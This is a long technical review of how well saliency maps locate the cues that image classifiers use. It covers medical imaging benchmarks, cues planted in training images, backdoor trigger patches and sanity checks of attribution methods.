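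For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the maps overlapped the reference outlines better than the benchmark radiologists' own outlines did. For consolidation, at least, the correct location was uncertain, because the radiologists' chosen points fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time. The maps' hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

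Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, tried a different kind of model on the same chest data. Their network cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately, and averages the results:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} s_{c,i}.$$

The map shows the terms $s_{c,i}$ of this sum, so it gives each patch's exact contribution. The network classified almost as well as an ordinary network of the same type, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.907 over the ten findings, against 0.908. The table compares hit rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

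| Finding | Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 22% (0–44) | 56% (27–82) | 85% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 20% (0–50) | 79% (50–100) | 100% |
| Support devices | 27% (22–32) | 67% (61–72) | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 38% (31–45) | 27% (21–34) | 97% |
| Mean of all ten findings | 38% | 49% | 81% |

The gain is convincing for support devices but uncertain for lung lesions, where the two intervals overlap. Another version of the map, which multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability, hit only 28% of lung lesions and 41% of support devices. Multiplying a whole map by one positive number cannot move its peak, so the difference may come from how the program averages maps over shifted copies of the image, each with its own probability. Which method does better also depends on the metric. For findings that the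 models correctly detected, Grad-CAM++ had a mean IoU of 0.24 and MedicalPatchNet at most 0.17.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found a similar gap in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), which tested 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark. The peak of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On X-rays from Hanoi, the DenseNet's maps hit pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lung, only 5% of the time.

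Even these hits may be partly due to position. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping beat the strongest of Qiu's moved boxes for only two of eight findings. Three radiologists beat it for four to seven findings, so people can pass this hard test.

### Cancers in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue can hide lesions on a mammogram because it looks white, as many lesions do. Jaheen's November 2026 audit tested whether saliency maps also get worse in dense breasts. It used 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer, and three networks trained to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Each map came from a network trained without images of the patient in the mammogram.

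A peak counted as a hit if it fell within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the chance hit rate does not explain the difference. Grad-CAM's energy lift was also 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, which means the ratio of saliency in the lesion to saliency in the background was 45% lower.

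Much of the gap arose because the two groups had different mixes of lesions. In dense breasts, 59% of the malignant views showed calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in other breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses (solid lumps), which is a factor of 3.5. An outline encloses the whole cluster, so the score also averages over the tissue between the specks, which may account for part of the difference.

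Jaheen used regression to compare lesions similar in type, size and other characteristics. The table gives the gap in energy lift, where negative numbers mean the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Unadjusted gap | Same adjustment for all methods | Separate adjustment for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 | −0.19 |
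| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 | −0.24 |

After adjustment, only occlusion's gap of −0.56 bits was statistically significant, and it came mostly from one network, EfficientNet. Jaheen also ran an exploratory analysis with a separate adjustment for each method. This fitted the data better, and no gap was significant under it.

Adjusting for lesion type may remove part of the effect of density, though. If dense tissue hides masses, so that radiologists find mainly calcifications there, density makes maps worse partly through lesion type. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, view angle and a marker of the scanner or site, the gap for Grad-CAM was still −0.51 bits. Whatever the reason, patients with dense breasts receive worse maps.

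One control that helps locate the cause is a map computed from the image alone, which marks small, visually prominent spots. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there do stand out less. The drop was larger for all three attribution methods, but after correction for multiple tests, the excess was significant only for occlusion.

The other control, a lesion-reliance test, measures the classifier directly. It fills in the lesion and its surroundings with neighbouring tissue and measures how far the malignancy score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The result was 0.34 lower on the calibrated logit scale in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment. The classifiers therefore relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, and a faithful map should show less heat on them.

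These results cover only lesions that a radiologist had already found, on digitised film from one dataset. The dataset doesn't include cancers completely hidden by dense tissue, which would be the most subtle.

### Brain tumours

Brain scans give some of the lowest scores. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) compared six classifiers with test accuracy between 94.5% and 95.6%. Experts had outlined the tumour in 165 images, where it filled 1.6% of the picture on average. Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, a small convolutional network, had the best hit rate at 25.5%, and many combinations of model and method stayed below 10%.

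Asare concludes that the maps localise tumours poorly. This is fair for the peaks, although their 25.5% hit rate is about 16 times the chance level for a random pixel. The advantage over a random point within the brain would be somewhat smaller. The best overlap scores, however, were very close to the maximum possible. Asare compared the tumour with the hottest 20% of each map, and a tumour filling 1.6% of the image can't have an IoU above $1.6/20 = 0.08$ with a region that large. The best mean IoU was 0.076. With EfficientNetV2-M, the hottest fifth of the Grad-CAM map nearly always contained most of the tumour, while the peak hit it only 13.9% of the time.

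Judging by those two numbers, the map may be good enough for checking whether a model uses roughly the right part of the brain, but not for finding an unknown cue of that size. It narrows the search only to a fifth of the image, and its hottest spot is usually not on the cue.

Of the 165 outlined images, 159 had a near-duplicate or another image of the same patient in the training folder. A model could therefore have classified some of them correctly by recognising the picture or the patient, without relying as much on the tumour.

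### A bad map or a model that uses something else

A developer cannot tell from any of these scores why a map missed the finding. The map may be unfaithful to the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else. The CheXlocalize paper sets out the combinations that lead to a poor score, and the table adds those that can lead to a good one.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
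|---|---|---|
| Model uses the finding | Usually a high score, unless the map is too coarse for the target | Usually a low score, and the developer may reject a good model |
| Model uses something else | Low score, although the map has exposed the problem | Usually a low score, but a lucky high one hides the problem |

Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the bottom row with a thought experiment. Every X-ray with a fracture in a dataset carries the letter "R", every X-ray without one carries an "L", and a network learns to use only the letters. One attribution method always highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. The random method sometimes hits a fracture and gets the higher score, although only the other method highlights the spurious cue that the network uses.

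Something similar happened with one of their real X-rays. The models had wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four maps highlighted the chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A score based on radiologists' outlines would give the maps no credit for this.

Improving the score can even make a map less faithful to the classifier. Qiu's PACE method multiplies a class activation map by a second map from a separate network. The second map marks patches that look unusual compared with other people's X-rays. PACE overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes when Qiu compared maps at equal area, but of the three methods tested, it agreed least with the changes in the classifier's output when Qiu covered parts of the image.

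Other evidence can sometimes show whether the map or the model is at fault. In Asare's benchmark, Grad-CAM on the transformer DINOv2-L put 42% of its heat in the outer tenth of the image and hit the tumour in only about 1 of 165 images. This map misleadingly suggested that the model relied on the background. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.4%, when Asare blacked out everything outside the brain. The peak of its occlusion map was also on the tumour in 27.5% of 40 images.

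MedicalPatchNet's map is built to show exactly how much each patch contributed, but its peak still missed the radiologists' outlines about half the time. The size of the patches must explain some of the misses. Many of the others probably occurred because the network's strongest evidence was outside the outline, or in only part of it. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of cardiomegaly, where radiologists mark the whole heart but a model may need only the edges that show how wide it is.

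Chapagai and colleagues tested whether an implausible map warns of a wrong prediction, using 303,768 decisions per model from three hospital datasets. They measured plausibility by the concentration of heat in the chest region. At the hospital where the DenseNet was trained, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones with an AUROC of 0.484, no better than guessing. In the Vietnamese data it reached 0.618, but the model's confidence did better, at 0.685. Adding the measure to an error detector based on confidence never helped by more than 0.011, and in the Vietnamese data it made the DenseNet's detector worse. The measure is crude, since a map can stay inside the chest and miss the lesion completely. But a hospital has no outline for a new patient, and without one a developer can check little more than this kind of plausibility.

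An outline shows where an expert sees the finding, and scoring a map against it assumes that the model should use that area. To judge the map separately from the model, a developer needs to know what the model actually uses, and one way to ensure this is to plant the cue in the images.

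## Rehearsing on cues planted in the training data

A model may not use a cue planted in its training data. Suppose a developer stamps a watermark on every cancer X-ray in a training set. The watermark then predicts the label perfectly, but the tumours may too, and a network that has learned to recognise tumours doesn't need the watermark. A saliency map that doesn't highlight the watermark may therefore be correct.

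Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making everything in the image except the planted cue useless for predicting the label. They recommend that developers train a few models this way and try the planned attribution method on them before examining the real model.

### Making the model depend on the cue

With two classes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$, and otherwise swap it for the other label. At $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, so nothing in the original pictures predicts them.
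2. Add a change, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive, and leave the negative images alone.
3. Train a network on these images and their new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images that went through the same two steps. A model that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for random labels. A model that does much better must be using the change.

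A model could also beat $p^*$ by luck. For a test set of $N$ images, the probability that a model ignoring the change still reaches accuracy $p$ is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With 200 test images and random labels, the probability of 95% accuracy is below 1 in $10^{43}$. If 90% of the labels stay unchanged, the probability is about 0.8%, so the same accuracy would be far weaker evidence.

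Without this step, a test can go wrong even when the planted cue is large. In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A map that marked the dog could therefore have been right. Cutting out the dog doesn't help much, because it leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background.

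### The effective region and the attribution share

The effective region of a change $m$ is the set of pixels that it alters:

$$\phi_m(x) = \{\, i : [q(m,x)]_i \neq x_i \,\},$$

where $q(m,x)$ is the image after the change. If the experiment uses several changes, the region for scoring is the union of all their effective regions, and it is the same for images of every class.

The union matters because a model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that marks the top edge is correct. Scoring that map against the bottom watermark alone would count this as an error. For the same reason, when a watermark could appear anywhere inside a rectangle, as in the bird photographs described below, the whole rectangle counts.

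The attribution share of a region $F$ is the part of the map's total that falls inside it:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A uniform map gets a share equal to the region's share of the image, which is the chance level. Zhou and colleagues expect a correct map to come close to 100% if the model has to use the region.

That target is probably too strict. High accuracy shows that the cue determines the label, but most saliency maps explain the score behind the label. If the watermark moves the score by 10 points and the scenery moves it by up to 4, the watermark always determines the label, so the model is always right. A faithful map could still put $4/14$, or 29%, of its attribution on the scenery. Zhou and colleagues regard the effect of such distractions as small because their models were over 95% accurate, but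 accuracy alone can't rule out an effect of this size.

The effective region is also only an outer limit, because a model may use just part of the change. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted a microscope-style circle in photographs of skin lesions and found that the maps of both its models marked only the circle's border. Leaving out the interior would lower those maps' overlap scores but not their attribution shares, since the border lies inside the region.

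*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the correct attributions for synthetic data can be trusted only when the experimenter also builds the model by hand, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Random labels rule out many of these models, because they leave only one region of the image with useful information. With a handmade model, the correct attributions are known more exactly, but the test reveals little about how saliency maps behave on the kind of network a developer plans to use.

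### Five changes to bird photographs

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked the four pairs of bird species that a network confused most often and collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a random pair with random labels and one type of change. The changes were the watermark, the noisy stripe, the blurred surroundings, the dimmed centre and a vertical stripe with shifted colours. About 70% of the networks reached 95% accuracy, and the researchers scored maps only for those. This filter is essential because a map can't reveal a planted cue that the network failed to learn.

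They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP did best. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image.

That is only 1.7 times the chance level, although no map could have scored more than 2.5 times chance with regions this large. SHAP's maps gave pixels inside the region about 3.3 times as much attribution as those outside, which is an energy lift of 1.7 bits on the measure from the previous section. But these are averages, and the results differed widely between types of change. A developer who doesn't know the cue also doesn't know which type they are dealing with.

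The weakness with missing watermarks, described earlier, makes the maps more likely to mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

Zhou and colleagues then scored the maps at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises from 50%, the model must be relying more on the change, so the attribution share should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations, the trend was very mild or noisy.

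Random labels create an unusual model with nothing else to learn, so another 120 models kept between 50% and 100% of the original labels. These models could combine the change with real features of the birds. To judge their maps, the researchers used the Shapley formula for two regions, with accuracy as the payoff. Let $M$ be the changed region and $O$ the rest of the image. An almost perfect model has accuracy 1 with $M$ available, at most $r$ with only $O$, and 0.5 with neither. The share of $M$ is then at least

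$$\frac{\tfrac12\,(1 - 0.5 + 1 - r)}{1 - 0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

If 80% of the labels are original, the changed region should get at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose, as expected. The plain gradient stayed within the allowed range for watermarks too, but only in images that had one. For the other four changes, even SHAP did not follow the expected pattern, although it approximates Shapley values. Part of the mismatch may arise because the standard for comparison divides up the model's accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up its output for one image.

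### Making the cue less visible

In the experiment most relevant to subtle cues, Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models for each type of change, in four groups of five. Within each group, the effective region stayed the same and only the visibility of the change varied.

| Change | What they varied | Least visible | Most visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred surroundings | Width of the blur (standard deviation) | 2 pixels | 10 pixels |
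| Dimmed centre | Loss of brightness at the centre, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Colour stripe | Size of the hue shift, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Noisy stripe | Share of pixels with random colours | 2% | 10% |
| Watermark | Font size | 7 pixels | 15 pixels |

SHAP's attribution share on watermarks rose consistently with font size. No other combination of method and change showed a consistent rise with visibility, and no method reliably found the less visible changes.

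If the model relies completely on the change, an ideal map gives it nearly 100% of the attribution at every level of visibility, so a flat trend is not a fault in itself. But the actual shares were mostly well below that and hard to predict. In the one case with a clear trend, SHAP worked worst on the small watermarks, which people are also most likely to miss.

Each trend line has five points with one model at each, so differences between training runs could hide a moderate effect. Font size also mixes two properties, since larger letters are easier to read and cover more pixels. The cues were also not extremely faint. Even the weakest dimming darkened the centre of the picture by about 25 of 255 grey levels, compared with 5 for the faint mark in the SmoothGrad example earlier. The maps were not tested on cues that faint, but their failures at 25 levels give little reason to expect them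 to do well.

### Large patches

Saliency maps can have trouble with planted cues that are easy to see. *What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven attribution methods on backdoored networks, which give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. It varied the trigger's size, position, colour, shape and texture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to test 16 methods.

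The researchers' triggers for this test were 64-by-64-pixel patches showing pictures such as a smiley or a clownfish. Each patch covered 8% of the image, about 28 times the area of a 12-pixel square. They blurred the edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect sharp borders. They put a patch at a random position in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the image's label. After training, a smiley made the network classify an image as "bullfrog" about 96% of the time, and the other three patches worked 92% to 98% of the time.

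They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and computed maps for 100 images with patches on each network. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods were only slightly better than the edge detector on average.

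The verdict on the edge detector depends on the metric. If the score is instead the average absolute difference between map and mask, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always lose to a completely blank map. This sounds damning, yet it partly reflects how the metric works. The blank map is wrong only on the patch, so its average error is 0.08. Now take a map with the value 0.6 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else. It singles out the patch perfectly, but its average error is

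$$0.918 \times 0.1 + 0.082 \times 0.4 = 0.125,$$

which is worse than the blank map. The correlation ignores such differences in scale and gives it a perfect 1. An edge detector draws strong lines all over the picture, which costs it a lot under absolute difference and less under correlation.

Correlation is the fairer choice here, but it has weaknesses. A map that marks only a quarter of the patch scores 0.48, even if the network uses only that quarter. Maps with both positive and negative values can score even lower, because the two signs cancel inside the patch. Two of the four patches worked only on one kind of object. A green star, for example, made the network label wallets "orangutan". In such images the wallet is part of the cause, and a faithful map would mark some of it.

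These objections weaken the result but don't overturn it, because a map that clearly showed the patch should beat an edge detector by a wide margin. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn such triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They got better results with tools that synthesise images containing the trigger. Occlusion's lead also may not carry over to subtle cues. A patch of 64 pixels is easy to cover and strongly affects the output, but the researchers note that occlusion struggles with small features, large features and combinations.

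### Cues that matter only in combination

A real model may use a cue only when something else is present. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark for this, called SMERF. Its images are black and 64 pixels wide, with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter A or B, a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. The small box fills 0.4% of the image, about the same share as a 14-pixel square in a 224-pixel-wide photograph.

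The label follows either a simple rule, which uses one object, or a complex rule, which uses several. One simple rule is "positive if the large box is present". In one complex rule, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. Kim and colleagues sorted the images into up to 12 types by which objects they contained, and checked that the network classified each type almost perfectly. They also compared images that differed in only one object to confirm which object changed the prediction.

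They tested ten leading methods, some in several versions, and counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods did not. Adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image, was the only method that succeeded on every image type under both simple rules.

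Under the five complex rules, the average share on relevant objects mostly fell below half. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every image type, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated Gradients, among the best methods overall, marked essentially every object whatever the rule, so a viewer could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed. In one image, the large box looked most important even though the network used only the letter.

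Requiring half of the attribution is demanding for the small box, since a map that gave it 40% would fail even though that is about 100 times chance. The benchmark also doesn't fully account for missing objects. When only the large box is present, the absence of the small box decides the label under the rule above. The small box could have appeared anywhere, so the effective region is the whole image by Zhou and colleagues' definition, yet the benchmark expects the map to mark only the large box. But every method also failed under this rule when both boxes were present, where this objection matters little.

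Black backgrounds should make the task easier. When Kim and colleagues replaced them with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below half, even under the simple rules.

### A marker that the maps found

In one planted-cue experiment, the maps worked very well. *Introduction to Computer Vision* trains a small network to tell cats from automobiles in 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with 300 training images per class. Every automobile in the training set has a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner. It trains a second network on the same photographs without the square. The table shows how often the highest point of each map fell on those 25 pixels, which would happen 2.4% of the time by chance.

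| Network and test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square, tested with it | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, tested with it | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, tested without it | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The labels here are the real ones, so high accuracy alone does not prove that the network uses the square. The drop in accuracy from 98% to 63% proves that it does. The network trained without the square is also a useful control, and its maps never peaked on the square. The maps in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment failed this check.

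The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner on 92% of images without the square. The textbook attributes this to the network's machinery being tied to that spot. The heat also makes sense as an explanation, because an empty corner is evidence for "cat". Zhou and colleagues' maps were worse at showing missing watermarks, but their watermarks moved around inside a rectangle, while the square was always in the same place when present.

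The choice of score explains part of the contrast with the bird photographs. If each of the 25 pixels in the corner had ten times the value of every other pixel, the map's hottest spot would always fall in the square, but the square's attribution share would be only 20%. The hit rate matters more to a developer who looks at the hottest spot first. The cue was also much easier to find because it was pure white, sharp-edged and always in the same place. The textbook leaves readers to test, as an exercise, whether Grad-CAM still finds the square when it is shrunk to 2 by 2 pixels or faded to grey.

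*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in varying shares of the training images for a zebra-versus-horse classifier, then ranked 12 parts of the image by their average attribution in LRP maps. When about 25% of the images had the watermark, it already ranked near the top, at about 2.3 on average, although accuracy on watermarked and clean test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarks in training, the rank rose only to about 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew to 50 points. The maps thus highlighted the watermark even when the gap in accuracy was small and the watermark was about as common as the copyright tag on the PASCAL horses. But the watermark was already listed as one of the 12 parts, so the test did not require anyone to discover it.

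### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers first cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how regions of training images influence a prediction, found that this limits the detail of gradient-based maps, because the values often look uniform within each patch. A 12-pixel square fits inside one 16-pixel patch in only about 10% of possible positions, and it then fills 56% of the patch. These patches are still finer than the cells of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid.

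The choice of method is also narrower for vision transformers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* planted timestamps in endoscopy images, in addition to its microscope circles. For its vision transformers, it used SHAP on segments of similar pixels because it found no reliable method that passes scores backwards through these networks. Using segments brings back the risk that a faint mark is grouped with the background and shares its score. A developer who moves from a convolutional network to a transformer should repeat the rehearsal, since the old results may not apply.

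Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks, including a transformer, Swin-Tiny, on their *Where's Waldo?* images. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes of shape from the same collection, so only the shape could predict the class and they didn't need random labels. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds that were not in the training data.

The same researchers also show why a developer should test the scoring method. They made a useless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. On ordinary photographs, it did about as well as real maps on Average Drop, a common score that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the model loses. Multiplying by 0.5 darkens the image but leaves it easy to recognise, so the model loses little confidence. Across their planted shapes, Average Drop agreed less with the known answers than any other score they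 tested.

### Planning a rehearsal

A developer can combine these designs into a rehearsal on their own images, using the same type of network and preparation steps as the real model. Planting the cue in the original files, before the program shrinks them, is best because the cue then loses as much detail as a real one would. The values below suit a network with 224-pixel inputs and refer to the size after shrinking.

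| Property | Values to try | What the range tests |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6, 12, 24 and 48 pixels | From a small part of one Grad-CAM cell to more than a whole cell |
| Contrast | 5, 15 and 50 grey levels | From well below the usual SmoothGrad noise to about its upper limit |
| Position | One fixed corner, or random | Whether the maps depend on the cue having a regular place |

This makes 24 combinations, and three training runs for each give 72 models. It makes sense to start with the largest and strongest cue, because if the maps miss that, there is little point in training the rest. A developer who worries about lighting or image quality should add a few models with dimming or blur, because results for small squares are weak evidence about cues that are spread out.

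Each model learns from random labels, and only those with at least 95% test accuracy count, because failure to learn a 6-pixel mark at 5 grey levels is a limitation of the network rather than the maps. The developer then scores images with and without the cue separately, using the attribution share and the hit rate, and compares the scores with the chance level, an edge detector and a uniform map. With 100 images, a hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, not counting differences between training runs.

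Random labels make the task easier than it will be in practice, so a second round should keep the real labels and plant the cue in, say, a quarter of one class's images. The developer can confirm that the model relies on the cue by removing it from test images and checking whether the output changes, as in the textbook's accuracy comparison. It also helps to show some of these maps to a colleague who doesn't know what the cue is, because a map can score well even when nobody looking at it can name the cue.

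A method that passes the rehearsal can show cues of those sizes and contrasts in similar models, but it may still miss an unknown cue that is fainter, has a different form or works only in combination with something else. The real model may also rely on its cue more weakly than the rehearsal models did on theirs, so that the map marks everything else more strongly. A good score also doesn't prove that the map responded to the model, since a method that marks anything sharp-edged would find a sharp-edged square too. A failure is easier to interpret. If the maps miss a 12-pixel mark that a model demonstrably depends on, a clean map of the real model doesn't help rule out a mark of that kind.

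## Telling what the model uses from what merely stands out

A saliency map may highlight a watermark because the model relies on it, or because the watermark is a bright patch with sharp edges, which some attribution methods highlight on almost any network. Both explanations fit the photographer's tag on the horse pictures, and a single map of a single model can't show which is right.

### Early warnings

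Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) that a saliency map can change even when the model behaves the same. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits, subtracted 1 from every pixel value, and adjusted the first layer to cancel the shift. Suppose a neuron computes $2x$ and the pixel value is 0.9, so it outputs 1.8. After the shift, the pixel value is −0.1 and the neuron computes $2x + 2$, which is still 1.8. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, a simple attribution method, gives 1.8 for the original network and −0.2 for the adjusted one.

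The maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also changed. Maps from the plain gradient stayed the same, as did those from Integrated Gradients when the baseline moved with the data. But when the researchers shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps of every version of Integrated Gradients they tried.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave nearly the same map throughout. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

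An analysis of a one-layer network suggests why a saliency map can outline an object even when the filters are untrained. In an area of even brightness, the same units switch on everywhere, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge, a different set of units switches on, so the gradient changes there.

After several blocks of the network were given random weights, a bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the signs of the pixel scores were unrelated to the original ones. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to a companion paper, argues that the comparison was at fault. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero in any network. If the comparison also ignores signs, these shared zeros make any two maps look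 alike. With signs included, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to zero. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a developer whose software displays absolute values.

LRP's developers objected to the test itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a correct map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In their own test, which blurred the highest-scored regions first, LRP and guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

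### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In their February 2026 study, Clark and colleagues avoided random weights by comparing networks that had all learned the same task. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 pixels wide. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with some text, and its pixels filled 12% of the image. In one version of the training data, the watermark was informative, appearing on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it was uninformative, appearing on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

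The table gives the AUROC of each group on three kinds of test data.

| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group relied on the watermark, since its score dropped from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The second group performed about equally well on all three.

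A useful attribution method should show this difference. Clark and colleagues measured the relative importance of the watermark area $W$, which is the average attribution of its pixels divided by the average over the whole image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|},$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels. A uniform map scores 1. At a score of 2, the watermark gets 24% of all the attribution.

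They tested Integrated Gradients and four other methods. Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between a baseline and noisy copies of the image. LRP-ε adds a stabilising term to the basic LRP rule, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently. They also scored a Laplace filter (a simple edge detector) and the image's own brightness values. These are the mean scores for cat photographs with a visible watermark. The scores for dogs were slightly lower.

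| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Every method scored between 0.99 and 1.24 on the same photographs without the watermark. Across all three groups, the watermark's visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the scores, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

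The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of training because it pools images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between the two groups inflates the total variance. Among watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variance. That is still a weak signal, and each score is an average over five networks, whereas a developer usually has one.

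The maps also did badly when the evidence was the absence of a cue. For the first group, an empty patch in the usual place is evidence for a cat, but Integrated Gradients gave that patch a score of only 1.11, compared with 1.03 in the group where it is uninformative.

### Inverted colours and lightness

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and every AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the score of the area it covered. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell in two of the groups and did not visibly change in the group trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark strongly.

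This is largely the baseline problem described earlier. On the new scale, a pale pixel's value falls from 0.9 to 0.1, close to the baseline of zero. The watermark is equally prominent to the eye on both scales, so its prominence can't fully explain the first result. For some methods, a large part of the effect comes from how the software stores brightness.

The lightness study used a cue spread over the whole picture. The researchers stored 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the informative version they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained on the informative version fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness stopped predicting the class, so these networks depended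 heavily on lightness.

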